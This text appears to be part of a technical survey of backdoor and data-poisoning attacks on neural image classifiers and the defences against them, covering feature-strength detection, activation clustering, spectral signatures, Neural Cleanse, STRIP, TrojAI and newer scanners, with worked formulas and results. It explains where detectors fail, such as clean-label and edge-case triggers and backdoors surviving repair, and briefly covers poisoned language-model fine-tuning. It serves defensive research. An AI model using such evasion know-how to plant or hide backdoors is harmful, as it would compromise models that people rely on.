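Khaddaj and colleagues sort existing defences by the assumptions they make, often without stating them.

| Assumption | How a defence uses it | What breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned and clean examples are separate in the internal representation | It removes outliers there | An attack designed to avoid this separation |
| The trigger is small or has a particular shape | It searches for a trigger of that kind | A larger object, such as a hat |
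| Poisoned examples do not improve accuracy on clean ones | It separates groups of examples that do not help each other | Some clean-label attacks |
| Features common enough to outnumber the poisoned examples are sufficient for good accuracy | It guarantees that a limited amount of poisoning cannot change an answer | Rare features that the model needs |

A defender who assumes the trigger is small must choose a size limit. The planted patches in the TrojAI round ranged from 85 to 3,200 pixels. When Liu and colleagues let ABS search for triggers of up to 3,200 pixels, it raised false alarms on more than 400 of the 552 clean models. A lower limit gives fewer false alarms but misses the large patches.

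Clean-label poisoning violates the assumption about accuracy because a picture of a bird with a trigger in the corner, labelled "bird", can still help the model learn to recognise birds.

Defences based on the assumption that common features are sufficient can give a mathematical guarantee. They train separate models on different parts of the data and combine their answers, so a few poisoned examples can affect only a few of the models. But a rare ordinary feature may also be missing from most of those models, and Feldman's work on memorisation suggests that accurate models need many such features. Khaddaj and colleagues note that these defences therefore lose accuracy or protect against only a small number of poisoned examples.

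### The trigger as the strongest feature

Khaddaj and colleagues instead make an assumption about the trigger's influence on the model rather than its appearance. They assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. They define a feature's strength as how much one more training example with that feature changes the model's output on other examples that have it.

To measure this, they use the margin $f(z;S')$. This is the score that a model trained on the subset $S'$ gives to the recorded label of example $z$, minus its highest score for any other label. For a horse with a red square labelled "dog", the margin is positive if the model answers "dog". Let $\Phi(S)$ be the examples in the training set $S$ that have feature $\phi$. The feature's output function is

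$$g_\phi(k)=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\Phi(S)}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{S'}\big[f(z;S')\ \big|\ |\Phi(S')|=k,\ z\notin S'\big]\Big]$$

This is the average margin on examples with the feature when the training subset contains exactly $k$ other examples that have it. The strength is the change from adding one more:

$$s_\phi(k)=g_\phi(k+1)-g_\phi(k)$$

For instance, if the average margin on red-square pictures is 2.00 after training with 300 other such pictures and 2.01 after training with 301, the feature's strength at 300 is 0.01. Khaddaj and colleagues expect a rare dog breed to be a strong feature, because each new picture of the breed noticeably improves accuracy on it. A feature such as sky or grass is weak because one more example changes little.

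The formal assumption compares the trigger only with other features that occur in the same number of training examples, $p$. It requires the trigger to be stronger than each of them by some positive amount at $k=\alpha p$, the average number of triggered examples in a random subset containing a share $\alpha$ of the training set.

The justification comes from adding up the strengths:

$$\sum_{k=0}^{p-1}s_\phi(k)=g_\phi(p)-g_\phi(0)$$

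Without poisoned examples, the model should rarely give triggered inputs the attacker's label, so $g_\phi(0)$ is low. A successful attack makes $g_\phi(p)$ high, so the strength must be substantial for some values of $k$, though not necessarily at $\alpha p$, where the method measures it.

An ordinary feature could also be stronger than the trigger. Khaddaj and colleagues reply that such a feature would itself make a more effective trigger, so a defence would have no reason to flag the weaker one instead. This is a good answer for a defender who cares only about a feature's effect on the model, but a defender who wants to know whether somebody tampered with the data has a reason to flag the weaker feature, because the attacker planted it.

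### Scoring the training examples

A defender who knew the feature could estimate its strength directly, but the unknown feature is what they are trying to find. Khaddaj and colleagues get around this with datamodels, an existing technique that predicts the margin on an example by adding up one weight for each training example in the subset:

$$\mathbb{E}[f(z;S')]\approx\sum_{i\in S'}w_{z,i}$$

The weight $w_{z,i}$ estimates how much including training example $i$ raises the margin on $z$. To find the weights, the researchers train many models on random subsets and compare their margins. They then prove that, if the weights are accurate, the strength of a feature found in $p$ of $n$ examples is approximately

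$$s_\phi(\alpha p)\approx\frac1p\sum_{z\in\Phi(S)}\left[\frac1p\sum_{i\in\Phi(S)}w_{z,i}-\frac1{n-p}\sum_{i\notin\Phi(S)}w_{z,i}\right]$$

The bracket is the average influence of examples with the feature minus the average influence of all the others. Suppose one red-square picture raises the margin on another by 0.012 on average, while a picture without the square raises it by 0.002. The strength is then 0.010.

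A defender can therefore search for the group of examples that most support each other's labels, without knowing what they have in common. Khaddaj and colleagues prove that the best group of size $p$ is exactly the poisoned set if the trigger's lead over other features is large enough relative to the error in the weights.

The defender does not know $p$, and an exact search takes too long. A commercial solver needed several days even for a simplified version. The researchers instead start with a random group and keep swapping examples as long as the total improves. They repeat the search 1,000 times for each of ten group sizes. An example's score is the number of final groups that contain it, with each group weighted by one over its size. They remove the highest-scoring tenth of the training set and train a new model on the rest.

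### How well it worked

Khaddaj and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 with eight attacks. The table gives the share of triggered test images that the model classified correctly, so higher is better. Activation clustering and spectral signatures look for unusual groups in the model's internal representation, while self-paced learning is based on the assumption that training on poisoned examples does not help the model classify clean ones. In some clean-label attacks, Khaddaj and colleagues altered the images to make them harder to classify, as Turner and colleagues had done.

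| Attack and poisoning rate | No defence | Activation clustering | Spectral signatures | Self-paced learning | Feature strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dirty-label, trigger A, 1.5% | 19.9% | 19.7% | 31.0% | 86.2% | 85.1% |
| Dirty-label, trigger A, 5% | 12.9% | 12.9% | 13.6% | 85.8% | 83.1% |
| Dirty-label, trigger B, 1.5% | 49.6% | 48.9% | 78.2% | 85.6% | 84.1% |
| Dirty-label, trigger B, 5% | 10.7% | 10.8% | 13.3% | 85.2% | 83.7% |
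| Clean-label, altered pictures, 1.5% | 75.6% | 82.8% | 85.4% | 85.9% | 83.7% |
| Clean-label, altered pictures, 5% | 41.9% | 51.1% | 85.6% | 86.1% | 84.8% |
| Clean-label, unaltered pictures, 5% | 71.7% | 73.3% | 82.7% | 82.3% | 84.0% |
| Clean-label, unaltered pictures, 10% | 52.1% | 56.8% | 71.9% | 71.3% | 84.7% |

Feature strength was the only method that kept accuracy above 83% against every attack. But self-paced learning did slightly better in six of the eight cases, and it lowered clean accuracy by less than one percentage point, compared with 1.6 to 3.3 points for feature strength. Self-paced learning did worse when the poisoned pictures had correct labels and were unaltered apart from the trigger. Those pictures are the most useful for learning the real class, so the method's assumption is least likely to hold for them.

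Part of the loss in clean accuracy comes from discarding unpoisoned data. At a poisoning rate of 1.5%, 750 of the 50,000 training images are poisoned, but the method removes 5,000, so at least 4,250 of those are clean. It would also remove a tenth of an unpoisoned dataset, because it ranks examples without testing whether an attack took place.

In one setting the central assumption failed. With trigger A at a poisoning rate of 5%, a random half of the training set contained about 1,250 poisoned pictures. These were enough to teach the model the trigger, so adding another made almost no difference and the trigger's measured strength was close to zero. The trigger's estimated influence was greater on a randomly chosen poisoned picture than on a randomly chosen clean one only 61% of the time, where 50% would be chance. When the researchers trained on random subsets of 30% instead, this rose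 to 99%.

A defender would find this problem harder to diagnose than the researchers, who knew which pictures were poisoned. The researchers also removed 20% of the data in this setting instead of 10%, because there were more poisoned pictures. A real defender would have to choose both percentages without that knowledge.

The method also requires a lot of computation, because each setting needed 100,000 trained models. With a small network that trained in about 40 seconds, this took roughly a day on 16 graphics processors. For a network that takes a day to train on one processor, the same procedure would need 100,000 processor-days.

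### Would it find an edge-case trigger?

All eight attacks added small marks to pictures. It is an open question whether an edge-case trigger would also be the strongest feature, with plausible arguments both ways.

Wang and colleagues' training data contained 196 pictures of Southwest aircraft labelled "truck". A model trained without them would probably classify most of them as airplanes, so their margin for "truck" would start well below zero. A successful attack raises that margin above zero, and the 196 pictures together must produce the increase. A correctly labelled group of the same size usually raises its own margin less, because other pictures in its class already help the model classify it correctly. This suggests that a wrong label would make the aircraft stand out.

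But a group of clean images, such as the rare dog breed, can also be strong. If the model initially mistakes the breed for another animal, the breed's margin also starts below zero and may rise quickly. Aircraft photographed from different angles have less in common than copies of one black square, so training on one picture may help the model less with the others. The method could then remove the dogs and keep the aircraft.

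Even if the assumption holds, the method would be hard to use in federated learning, because the server cannot train models on random subsets of data it does not have.

The closest available evidence comes from Wenger and colleagues, who used objects already in photographs, such as jeans and chairs, as triggers. They tested four detection methods on six such datasets. Neural Cleanse, which searches for a small trigger, identified the right target label in 16% of the models. Activation clustering found 9.7% of the poisoned pictures. STRIP, which checks whether the model's answer stays the same when other images are laid over the input, found 4%.

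Spectral signatures found 65% of the poisoned pictures, but removing the flagged pictures and retraining lowered the attack's success by only 4% on average. In most of the study's experiments, one training picture in five was poisoned. If that was the rate here, about one in twelve of the remaining pictures would still have been poisoned, which may explain why the backdoor survived. None of the four methods measures feature strength, and jeans are far more common than one airline's aircraft, so these results leave the question open.

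### Cheaper versions and known failures

Several methods use less computing to estimate which training examples influence an answer, a task called data attribution. Khaddaj and colleagues suggest that one of them, TRAK, could replace datamodels. *Delta-Influence* (2024) says repeated retraining takes too much computing to be practical even for moderately large models, and uses influence functions instead. These estimate how a prediction would change if one training example counted slightly more or less. They need far less computing than retraining but are often less reliable for complex models.

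Much of the later work also starts with more information, an input that has already set off the backdoor. The task is then to find the training examples responsible for the model's answer. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) tested this with small black-and-white patches and found the responsible examples almost perfectly, while methods that use influence functions did poorly. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) fine-tuned language models on 5,000 examples, 5% of them poisoned. A method that traced the models' internal representations found nearly all the poisoned examples, but methods that compared only gradients, the adjustments training would make to the weights, performed poorly.

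The result can also depend on which part of the model's output the researchers measure. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026) tested this on a language model that answers science questions and explains its answers. A gradient-based method for finding the backdoor examples had an average precision of 0.296 when it measured the margin between possible answers. When it measured how well the model predicted the explanation, its average precision fell to 0.089, slightly below the 0.105 for random guessing.

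A known failure provides some of the outside information that the dataset lacks. With an edge-case trigger, an innocent user might report that the model called a Southwest aircraft a truck. Attribution could then lead the developer to the mislabelled photographs, though only after the backdoor had affected someone.

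## Searching data and models for patch triggers

If nobody has reported a wrong answer yet, a developer can look for a patch in the training data, the finished model, or the inputs that arrive once the model is in use. Where they can look depends on how they got the model. Someone who trained it has the data, while someone who downloaded it usually has only the weights and a few clean examples. A customer of an online service may see only the model's answers.

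### Looking for a second group in the training data

In a patch attack with the target label "dog", the training pictures labelled "dog" include both real dogs and other pictures with the patch. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (2018) is based on the idea that the network gives both groups the same label for different reasons. It recognises real dogs by their features, but in a poisoned picture it detects the features of, for example, a horse or a truck together with the trigger. The two groups may therefore lie apart in the network's internal representation.

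In activation clustering, the defender looks for this gap one label at a time. They train a network on the untrusted data, run the training examples through it and record the activations of the last hidden layer. For each label, they reduce these activations to a few dimensions, because clustering works poorly in very high dimensions, and divide them into two groups with k-means. K-means picks two centres, assigns each example to the nearer one, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. In the 2018 study, k-means was the best of four clustering methods for speed and accuracy.

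However, k-means divides every label into two groups, whether or not the data contain poison, as *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) points out. The defender needs another test to decide whether the division means anything. One option is the silhouette score. For example $i$, let $a_i$ be the average distance to the other members of its own group and $b_i$ the average distance to the members of the other group. Then

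$$s_i = \frac{b_i - a_i}{\max(a_i, b_i)}$$

An example scores 0.75 if its average distance is 2 from its own group and 8 from the other group, and 0.17 if those distances are 5 and 6. A high average score for a label means its two groups are well separated, which the defender treats as a sign of poisoning.

Clean classes can also contain two natural groups, such as aircraft on a runway and aircraft in the sky. Tao and colleagues compared silhouette scores for sets of clean images with scores for sets that also included images containing natural triggers, which they had found in ordinary models. Many clean sets looked more suspicious than sets with triggered images. Natural triggers are a hard test because they consist of features the network already uses, but the clean sets with high scores would be false alarms in any search. The 2021 overview also reports that poisoned and clean representations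 in CIFAR-10 do not separate well with a trigger as small as a single pixel.

*Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018) proposes a score for each training example instead of a division into two groups. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025), which applies the method to models of program code, sets out the procedure. After training a network, the defender takes all the examples with one label and computes the mean $\hat R$ of their representations. They subtract this mean from each representation $R(x_i)$ and stack the results in a matrix. A standard calculation, singular value decomposition, then gives the direction $v$ along which the examples vary most. Each example's score is its squared distance from the mean along that direction:

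$$\tau_i = \big((R(x_i) - \hat R)\cdot v\big)^2$$

The defender removes the examples with the highest scores and trains a new network on the rest.

The method works if the poisoned examples cause most of the variation in some direction. Suppose the representations of real dogs have a variance of 4 along one direction and 1 along another, and the poisoned pictures lie 10 units away along the second direction. If the poisoned pictures make up a share $\varepsilon$ of the examples labelled "dog", they add $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\times 10^2$ to the variance there. With $\varepsilon = 5\%$, this brings the variance to 5.75, above the 4 along the first direction, so $v$ points along the second. The poisoned pictures also move the mean by 0.5 units, so a picture at the centre of the clean group scores $0.5^2 = 0.25$, while one at the centre of the poisoned group scores $9.5^2 \approx 90$.

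If only 0.5% of the examples are poisoned, the variance along the second direction is 1.5, still less than the variance of 4 from ordinary differences between dogs. The direction $v$ then follows those differences, and the method removes images of unusual dogs. Applying the method to each label separately helps the defender by raising the poisoned share. In the CIFAR-10 patch experiment, the 150 poisoned images were 0.3% of the whole training set but about 3% of the images with the target label.

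In the original experiments, spectral signatures removed many, and often all, of the poisoned examples. After retraining, the network's error rate on triggered images was within 1% of a clean-trained network's. Later results were less consistent. Clustering and spectral signatures both did poorly against some simple patches when Khaddaj and colleagues compared them with their own feature-strength detector. Both methods assume that the trigger sets poisoned examples apart from clean ones with the same label.

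### Reconstructing a trigger from the model

A defender who doesn't have the training data can try to recover the trigger from the model. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) introduced the best-known method. If a model has a patch backdoor for "dog", a small patch is enough to make it classify pictures of every class as "dog", whereas a clean model should require a large change. The defender therefore looks for the smallest patch that works for each label and checks whether one label needs a much smaller patch than the others.

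The search uses the mask formula for patches. For a candidate label $t$, a set $X$ of clean images and a model $f$ whose weights stay fixed, the defender solves

$$\min_{m,\,p}\ \sum_{x\in X}\mathcal{L}\big(f((1-m)\cdot x + m\cdot p),\,t\big)\;+\;\lambda\sum_j |m_j|$$

The first sum is low when the model gives label $t$ to images with the patch. The second adds up the mask's values, so it is low when the patch covers few pixels. The number $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two. The defender starts with an arbitrary mask $m$ and pattern $p$ and adjusts both in small steps, much as training adjusts weights. The defender repeats this search for every label.

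Suppose a model has ten classes and the searches produce masks of these sizes: 96, 101, 88, 110, 93, 105, 99, 14, 90 and 102. The median is 97.5. The distances from the median range from 1.5 to 83.5, and their own median, called the median absolute deviation, is 6.0. Multiplying it by 1.4826 gives 8.9. This factor makes the result comparable to a standard deviation when the data follow a bell curve. The anomaly score of the class with the mask of size 14 is

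$$\frac{|14 - 97.5|}{1.4826 \times 6.0} \approx 9.4$$

This is far above the usual threshold of 2, so the defender concludes that the model probably has a backdoor with this class as its target. The next most extreme class, with a mask of 110, scores 1.4. Only unusually small masks count as evidence. Medians are useful here because one extreme value hardly affects them. With the mean and standard deviation, the class with a mask of 14 would score only 2.9, because its own value lowers the mean and raises the standard deviation.

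A threshold of 2 is less strict than it seems because the defender tests every class. If the mask sizes of a clean model followed a bell curve, each class would have about a 2.3% chance of falling that far below the median. At least one class would do so in about 21% of clean models with ten classes and about 99% of those with 200. Real mask sizes need not follow a bell curve, so the defender has to calibrate the threshold on models known to be clean. Yu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection*, found that the best threshold changed with the network and the dataset. In their tests, Neural Cleanse took about six minutes per model to search every label on CIFAR-10 and more than 24 hours on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes.

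#### What the search assumes

Neural Cleanse assumes that the trigger is small, that one fixed pattern works on most images, and that all triggered images receive the same target label. A backdoor that turns each digit into the next one violates the third assumption because the target label depends on the original digit. The method also fits poorly with a sticker that affects only stop signs, because it searches for one patch that works on images of every class.

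Veldanda, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *NNoculation*, tested the method on eight backdoored networks with varied triggers, including sunglasses, lipstick, combinations of marks and a digit-shifting backdoor. The method identified the correct target label for two, one triggered by a Post-it note on road signs and the other by a photographic filter that changed the whole picture. The filter result is surprising because the method was built to find small patches. For the sunglasses, the reconstructed patterns had the wrong size, shape and colour.

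An inaccurate reconstruction that captures only part of a trigger can still help weaken a backdoor, even if it doesn't remove it. Veldanda and colleagues retrained two backdoored networks with the patterns the method found, and the attack success rate fell from nearly 100% in both. It fell to 38% for the sunglasses trigger, where they gave the method the attacker's chosen label, and to 12% for the Post-it note, where the method found the label without help.

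Some triggers have no patch to reconstruct. Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022) observe in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* that existing reconstruction methods assume a static pattern in the image and fail when the trigger is a change of artistic style.

### Checking inputs as they arrive

A defender who can only send inputs to the model can check them one at a time. *STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) proposes laying various other pictures over each incoming image and watching how the model's answers change. If a clean photograph of a horse is mixed with pictures of a ship, a cat and a lorry, the answers should vary. If the photograph carries a strong trigger patch, the patch may remain visible in every mixture, so the model keeps answering "dog", the label the attacker chose.

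STRIP measures this uncertainty as entropy. With $N$ mixtures, and $q_{n,i}$ for the probability that the model gives class $i$ on mixture $n$, the average entropy is

$$H = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_i q_{n,i}\log_2 q_{n,i}$$

A mixture with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% for three classes has an entropy of about 1.5 bits, while one with 99% for "dog" and 1% for another class has about 0.08 bits. The defender measures $H$ for inputs known to be clean, sets a low threshold that few of them fall below, and rejects any new input whose $H$ is below it.

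STRIP mixes each input with other pictures and assumes that a trigger will survive the mixing and lead to one label whatever else the picture shows. Veldanda and colleagues set the threshold so that STRIP rejected 5% of clean inputs. It then missed 7.6% of faces with the sunglasses trigger, but 90% of road signs with a Post-it note in varying positions. The note may have been too faint once another picture covered it. STRIP also missed 98% of triggered digits when the backdoor made the model label each digit as the next one, probably because mixing in another digit changes which wrong label the backdoor produces.

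Rejecting 5% of clean inputs, as STRIP did, would be a serious problem for a large service. Out of ten million inputs a day, STRIP would reject about 500,000 clean ones. If 100 of the day's inputs carried the trigger and STRIP caught them all, the operator would still have about 5,000 false alarms for every real one. A security door could ask a person for a second photograph, but a service with millions of users would need a second check that uses few resources.

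### Three kinds of trace

Tajalli and colleagues measured how much evidence ten attacks left in the picture, in the network's internal representation and in its weights. They used the four image collections from their patch experiments. They knew the trigger and the poisoned examples, so they could measure traces that a defender might not be able to find. The table gives their overall assessment of each family of attacks.

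| Kind of attack | Trace in the picture | Trace in the representation | Trace in the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple patch or overlay | Small to mixed | Large | Large |
| Faint change to the whole picture | Small | Mixed | Mixed to large |
| Built to blend in with clean representations | Mixed | Small | Mixed |
| Clean-label | Large | Small to mixed | Small |
| Attacker controls training or edits the model | Mixed | Large | Mixed to large |

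Every family left more than a small trace in at least one of the three places. For the simple patch on CIFAR-10, the silhouette score between clean and poisoned examples was 0.51 at a poisoning rate of 5% and 0.36 at 0.3%. So the two groups were still fairly distinct at a rate low enough to make the patch hard to find by eye.

For the weights, Tajalli and colleagues introduced a measure that combines two properties of each channel, the output of one filter in a convolutional layer. Let $R_j$ be the change that the trigger causes in channel $j$'s activations in the backdoored network, divided by the change in a clean network. Let $U_j$ be an estimate of how strongly the channel can influence what follows. Their measure is

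$$\mathrm{TUP}_j = R_j\,U_j$$

A high value means a channel responds to the trigger and can affect the answer. On CIFAR-10 at a 5% poisoning rate, the average was higher for the patch (16.2) than for an overlay (3.7).

Computing $R_j$ requires the trigger, which a defender does not have. The influence estimate alone does not require it, but separates patched from clean networks much less clearly. Its highest value was 6.6 in the patched CIFAR-10 network and 6.1 in the clean one. On CIFAR-100, it was 4.6 in the patched network and 4.9 in the clean one. A defender who has only the weights can therefore find almost no trace of a backdoor that $R_j$ would make obvious.

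Triggers that were harder to see were not harder to find inside the network. Across 76 combinations of attack, dataset and poisoning rate, the rank correlation between traces in the picture and traces in the weights was −0.24. This relationship is weak, but the correlation would be positive if stealth were a single property.

The attacks designed to make triggered images blend in with clean ones in the model's representations left smaller traces there, but they were often unreliable. At a 0.3% poisoning rate, the patch version succeeded on 92% of triggered CIFAR-10 images but on fewer than 3% in each of the other three datasets. At 5%, its success ranged from 20% to 67%, while an overlay version exceeded 90% on three of the four datasets. Some of the small traces therefore belonged to backdoors that had barely formed. Even after Tajalli and colleagues excluded attacks with success rates below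 80%, no attack had the smallest trace in all three places. However, the attack with the smallest trace in the representation had only one successful configuration left.

They also tested ten defences on CIFAR-10 and Imagenette. Methods that reconstruct triggers tended to do better when the trace in the image was large, and methods that examine representations did better when the gap in the representations was large. No single measurement predicted how every defence would perform. Although a simple patch is hard to notice in an accuracy test, it may not be hard to find inside the network if the defender looks where it has left a trace and has some way to recognise it.

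### What the TrojAI programme found

The TrojAI programme tested whether detectors could do this without knowing the trigger. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), a US government agency that funds research for the intelligence services, announced the programme in 2019 and started work in 2020. Research teams submitted detectors, and evaluators ran them on models the teams had not seen. The programme focused on finished models rather than training data.

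The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes two main approaches. Weight analysis checks a model's parameters for statistical irregularities without running any inputs through the model. It is fast and works best on small models when the defender has a reference set of similar ones. It is much less effective on large, complex models, where the backdoor's effect on the weights is too small to stand out. Trigger inversion, the programme's name for trigger reconstruction, takes far more computing but was arguably the most successful approach in the competition, especially in later rounds with larger models.

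Liu and colleagues tested EX-RAY on image classifiers from an early round, where it raised fewer false alarms but missed more planted patches. Reese and colleagues warn against expecting a method to work on other kinds of system. Detectors built for images often failed on language models, and the teams had to do substantial new work for each kind.

Because models can also develop natural triggers, some of the programme's detectors were also useful for finding ordinary faults. Reese and colleagues recommend combining safeguards such as checks on where data and models came from, filters on inputs, and monitoring after deployment, because none is sufficient alone.

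### Faster scanners

The scanner that Yu and colleagues published in 2026 belongs to the weight-analysis family, but it examines only the last layer. This layer turns the internal representation $r$ into a score for each class, $z_i = w_i\cdot r + b_i$, with a row of weights $w_i$ and a constant $b_i$ for each class. Suppose a trigger shifts the representation by $\delta$. For the target class $t$ to win against another class $j$, the model needs

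$$(w_t-w_j)\cdot r + (w_t-w_j)\cdot\delta + (b_t-b_j) > 0$$

On a picture of a horse, the first term is strongly negative when $j$ is "horse" and $t$ is "dog". The other terms must outweigh it, so training tends to align the weights for "dog" with the trigger's shift or to raise the constant for "dog". Either change can make the target class look different from the other classes.

The change depends on the network and the trigger. Yu and colleagues found unusually large average weights for the target class in some models, while another mainly had an unusually large constant. They therefore calculated up to 62 statistics for each class, such as the mean, spread and length of its row of weights. The scanner compares the pattern of these statistics with the average pattern of clean models, flags a model that differs too much, and reports the class with the most unusual score.

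The paper compared the method with Neural Cleanse and other methods on 1,200 backdoored and 210 clean models. The triggers included patches, overlays and changes to the whole image.

| Dataset | Neural Cleanse: backdoors found | Neural Cleanse: false alarms | Last-layer scanner: backdoors found | Last-layer scanner: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
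| CIFAR-10 | 52.8% | 18.2% | 88.3% | 1.5% |
| German traffic signs | 54.2% | 12.8% | 99.0% | 0% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 69.6% | 15.9% | 97.9% | 2.3% |

Overall, the scanner detected 97.2% of the backdoored models and raised false alarms on 1.0% of the clean ones, taking about a millisecond per model. Yu and colleagues report an overall detection rate of 45.3% for Neural Cleanse, but that is lower than its rate on each of the four datasets. Averaging those four rates, weighted by the number of models, gives 58.3%. Much of the shortfall comes from triggers Neural Cleanse was not designed to find, since it did well on simple patches.

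On the full collection of 4,320 backdoored and 382 clean models, the scanner found the same share of backdoors, 97.2%, but its false-alarm rate rose to 4.2%. The higher false-alarm rate matters when backdoors are rare. If 100 of the 10,000 models on a download site had a backdoor, the scanner would flag about 97 of them along with about 415 clean models, so roughly four out of five alarms would be false. A slower method such as trigger reconstruction could then examine the roughly 512 flagged models instead of all 10,000.

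The scanner also relied on reference models that a defender may not have. Yu and colleagues set its thresholds using 160 clean and 864 backdoored models trained on the same datasets. In another test, the scanner had no reference models and looked for outliers in a mostly clean collection. With one backdoored model for each combination of network and dataset, it found all 18 and raised one false alarm among 382 clean models. This would work for a site that hosts many similar models, but not for a developer with a single unusual one. Detectors of all these kinds generally do worse against attackers who know how they work, and Yu and colleagues found the same for their scanner.

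### Larger and spread-out patches

Searching for a small patch works less well as the patch grows, because a large patch no longer stands out by its size. Yu and colleagues' scanner avoids this problem because it doesn't search for a patch. They tested it on 360 models with eight patches that varied in size, position and colour, and it detected the backdoor in 332 of the models. Most of the misses came from one small network trained on CIFAR-10, where it detected only 8 of 32. They suggest that this network spreads the backdoor's effect over several final layers, so less of it appears in the last one.

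*Beyond Small Patches* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) instead presents TRIM, a method that cleans the inputs and needs only the model's answers. TRIM divides an incoming picture into regions, fills in one region at a time with plausible content and checks whether the model's answer changes. If filling in a yellow square changes "speed limit" to "stop", TRIM marks the square as suspect. It then fills in all the suspect regions before the model gives its final answer.

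Filling in the main object would also change the answer, so TRIM ignores regions that cover more than a quarter of the picture. It therefore assumes that the trigger is no larger than that, which is a much looser assumption than the one made in a search for the smallest patch. The table shows the attack success rate before and after cleaning and, where Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy report it, the share of clean inputs that raised a false alarm.

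| Dataset and trigger | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, TRIM | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, patch of 3 by 3 pixels | 97.2% | 3.3% | – |
| CIFAR-10, patch of 7 by 7 pixels | 99.0% | 0.6% | – |
| CIFAR-10, two separate patches | 91.6% | 3.5% | 5.2% |
| CIFAR-10, trigger spread over several places | 88.2% | 2.0% | 2.9% |
| CIFAR-10, trigger that differs for each image | 98.1% | 16.3% | 5.1% |
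| ImageNet-10, trigger that looks like part of the scene | 91.6% | 5.1% | 6.2% |

The larger patch was easier to remove than the smaller one, perhaps because it is easier to isolate as a region. At 7 by 7 pixels, it still covers only about 5% of a CIFAR-10 image, while sunglasses or a bandana can cover much more of a face. TRIM does not have to find every part of a spread-out trigger, because removing some parts can be enough to change the answer. Two patches can be harder to detect if each can produce the target label alone, because filling in only one leaves the answer unchanged and TRIM may miss both.

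Cleaning also makes the model less accurate on ordinary pictures. For the 3-by-3 patch, clean accuracy fell from 91.3% to 87.2% on CIFAR-10 and from 85.1% to 78.7% on ImageNet-10, a set of larger photographs in ten classes. Other defences reduce accuracy more. Against the 7-by-7 patches, FLARE reduced the average attack success rate to 7%, but clean accuracy fell from 83% to 46%. TRIM's speed depends on how it fills in regions. A simple method takes about 0.02 seconds per region, while an image generator takes almost six seconds, which is too slow for a car approaching a road sign.

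### Removing the trigger but not the backdoor

After finding a trigger, a defender can add it to clean images, label them correctly and retrain the model on them. The trigger then usually stops working, but Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) found in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* that other changes to the image can still produce the attacker's label.

To explain this, they averaged the network's internal representations of images with the trigger and of the same images without it, and took the difference as the backdoor's direction. When they moved the representations of 100 clean CIFAR-10 images along this direction, the average probability of the target label rose from about 7% to almost 100%. A network compresses many different pictures into similar representations, so changes that look nothing like the original patch may move an image's representation in the same direction.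 Retraining on the patch corrects the network's response to that patch but may leave its response to the direction unchanged.

They tested two repair methods on CIFAR-10 networks with four kinds of trigger. One method retrains the network while disturbing its neurons, and the other trains it to imitate a clean network. After repair, the original patch trigger worked on 12% and 9% of images, about what chance would give with ten classes, but alternative triggers still worked on 81% and 63%. Across all four kinds, the original triggers worked on 8% to 21% of images, and the alternatives on 63% to 87%.

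These figures probably overstate how much of the backdoor survived. Abad, Franch and colleagues computed a separate alternative trigger for each image, and a similar search can produce adversarial examples for a network with no backdoor. They checked that the original triggers did not work on clean networks, but they did not report searching for alternative triggers on those networks. It is therefore unclear how many of the successes depended on the backdoor, though the shared direction in the representation suggests that at least some did. A single patch that worked on many images after repair would be stronger evidence, but they leave the search for one to future work.

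This result helps detection because a defender does not have to recover the attacker's exact patch. Any change that reliably activates the backdoor is enough to flag the model, just as part of a pair of sunglasses was enough to weaken a backdoor. But testing a repaired model only with the known trigger is not enough. Drawing on the TrojAI work, Reese and colleagues similarly call complete removal an unsolved problem, because repairs can reduce the danger without establishing that the model is clean.

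A developer who has the training data can remove the suspicious examples and train a new model instead of repairing the old one. This works only if the search finds nearly all the poisoned examples. Turner and colleagues' dirty-label attack on CIFAR-10 was very successful with 75 poisoned images, so a search that found half of 150 poisoned images could leave enough to plant the backdoor again.

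## Screening out edge-case triggers and the cost to honest minorities

Methods built for patches rely on a mark that triggered inputs share, a clean version of the input for comparison, or something artificial in the input. A photograph of a Southwest aircraft has none of these. An edge-case attacker adds nothing to the picture, so trigger reconstruction may have nothing to find, and a filter that looks for signs of editing would find none. TRIM would have to fill in the aircraft itself.

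Researchers have tested only some of these claims. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2020) argues from the design of Neural Cleanse, without testing it, that it cannot find semantic triggers. In the nearest experiment, by Wenger and colleagues, Neural Cleanse usually failed on triggers such as jeans, but jeans are still an object that many triggered pictures share. *DeBackdoor* (2025) tested a detector on a trigger that is part of the scene, a green meadow behind a ram, and the detector did much better than earlier ones. A meadow is also a shared feature, and a fairly common one. The claims about the missing clean version and the natural look of the inputs rest on reasoning about how the methods work.

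Berta, Danner and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario*, studied backdoors that respond to natural pictures unrelated to the model's task. They point out that researchers had never evaluated most detectors on such backdoors, and they found that general-purpose detectors did poorly. Their own method doesn't look for a trigger. Instead, a consumer protection authority hires a company to train a model, then trains fewer than 30 models itself, some clean and some with backdoors. It scores the company's model $\theta$ by its typical distance from the clean ones:

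$$s(\theta) = \operatorname{median}_i\, d(\theta, \theta_i)$$

The authority sets a threshold using its own models and treats a score above it as evidence of a backdoor. With the best distance measure, the scores often separated clean and backdoored models completely. However, the authority needs the full clean training set and the exact training procedure, and the server in federated learning has no training set.

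### What the server can measure

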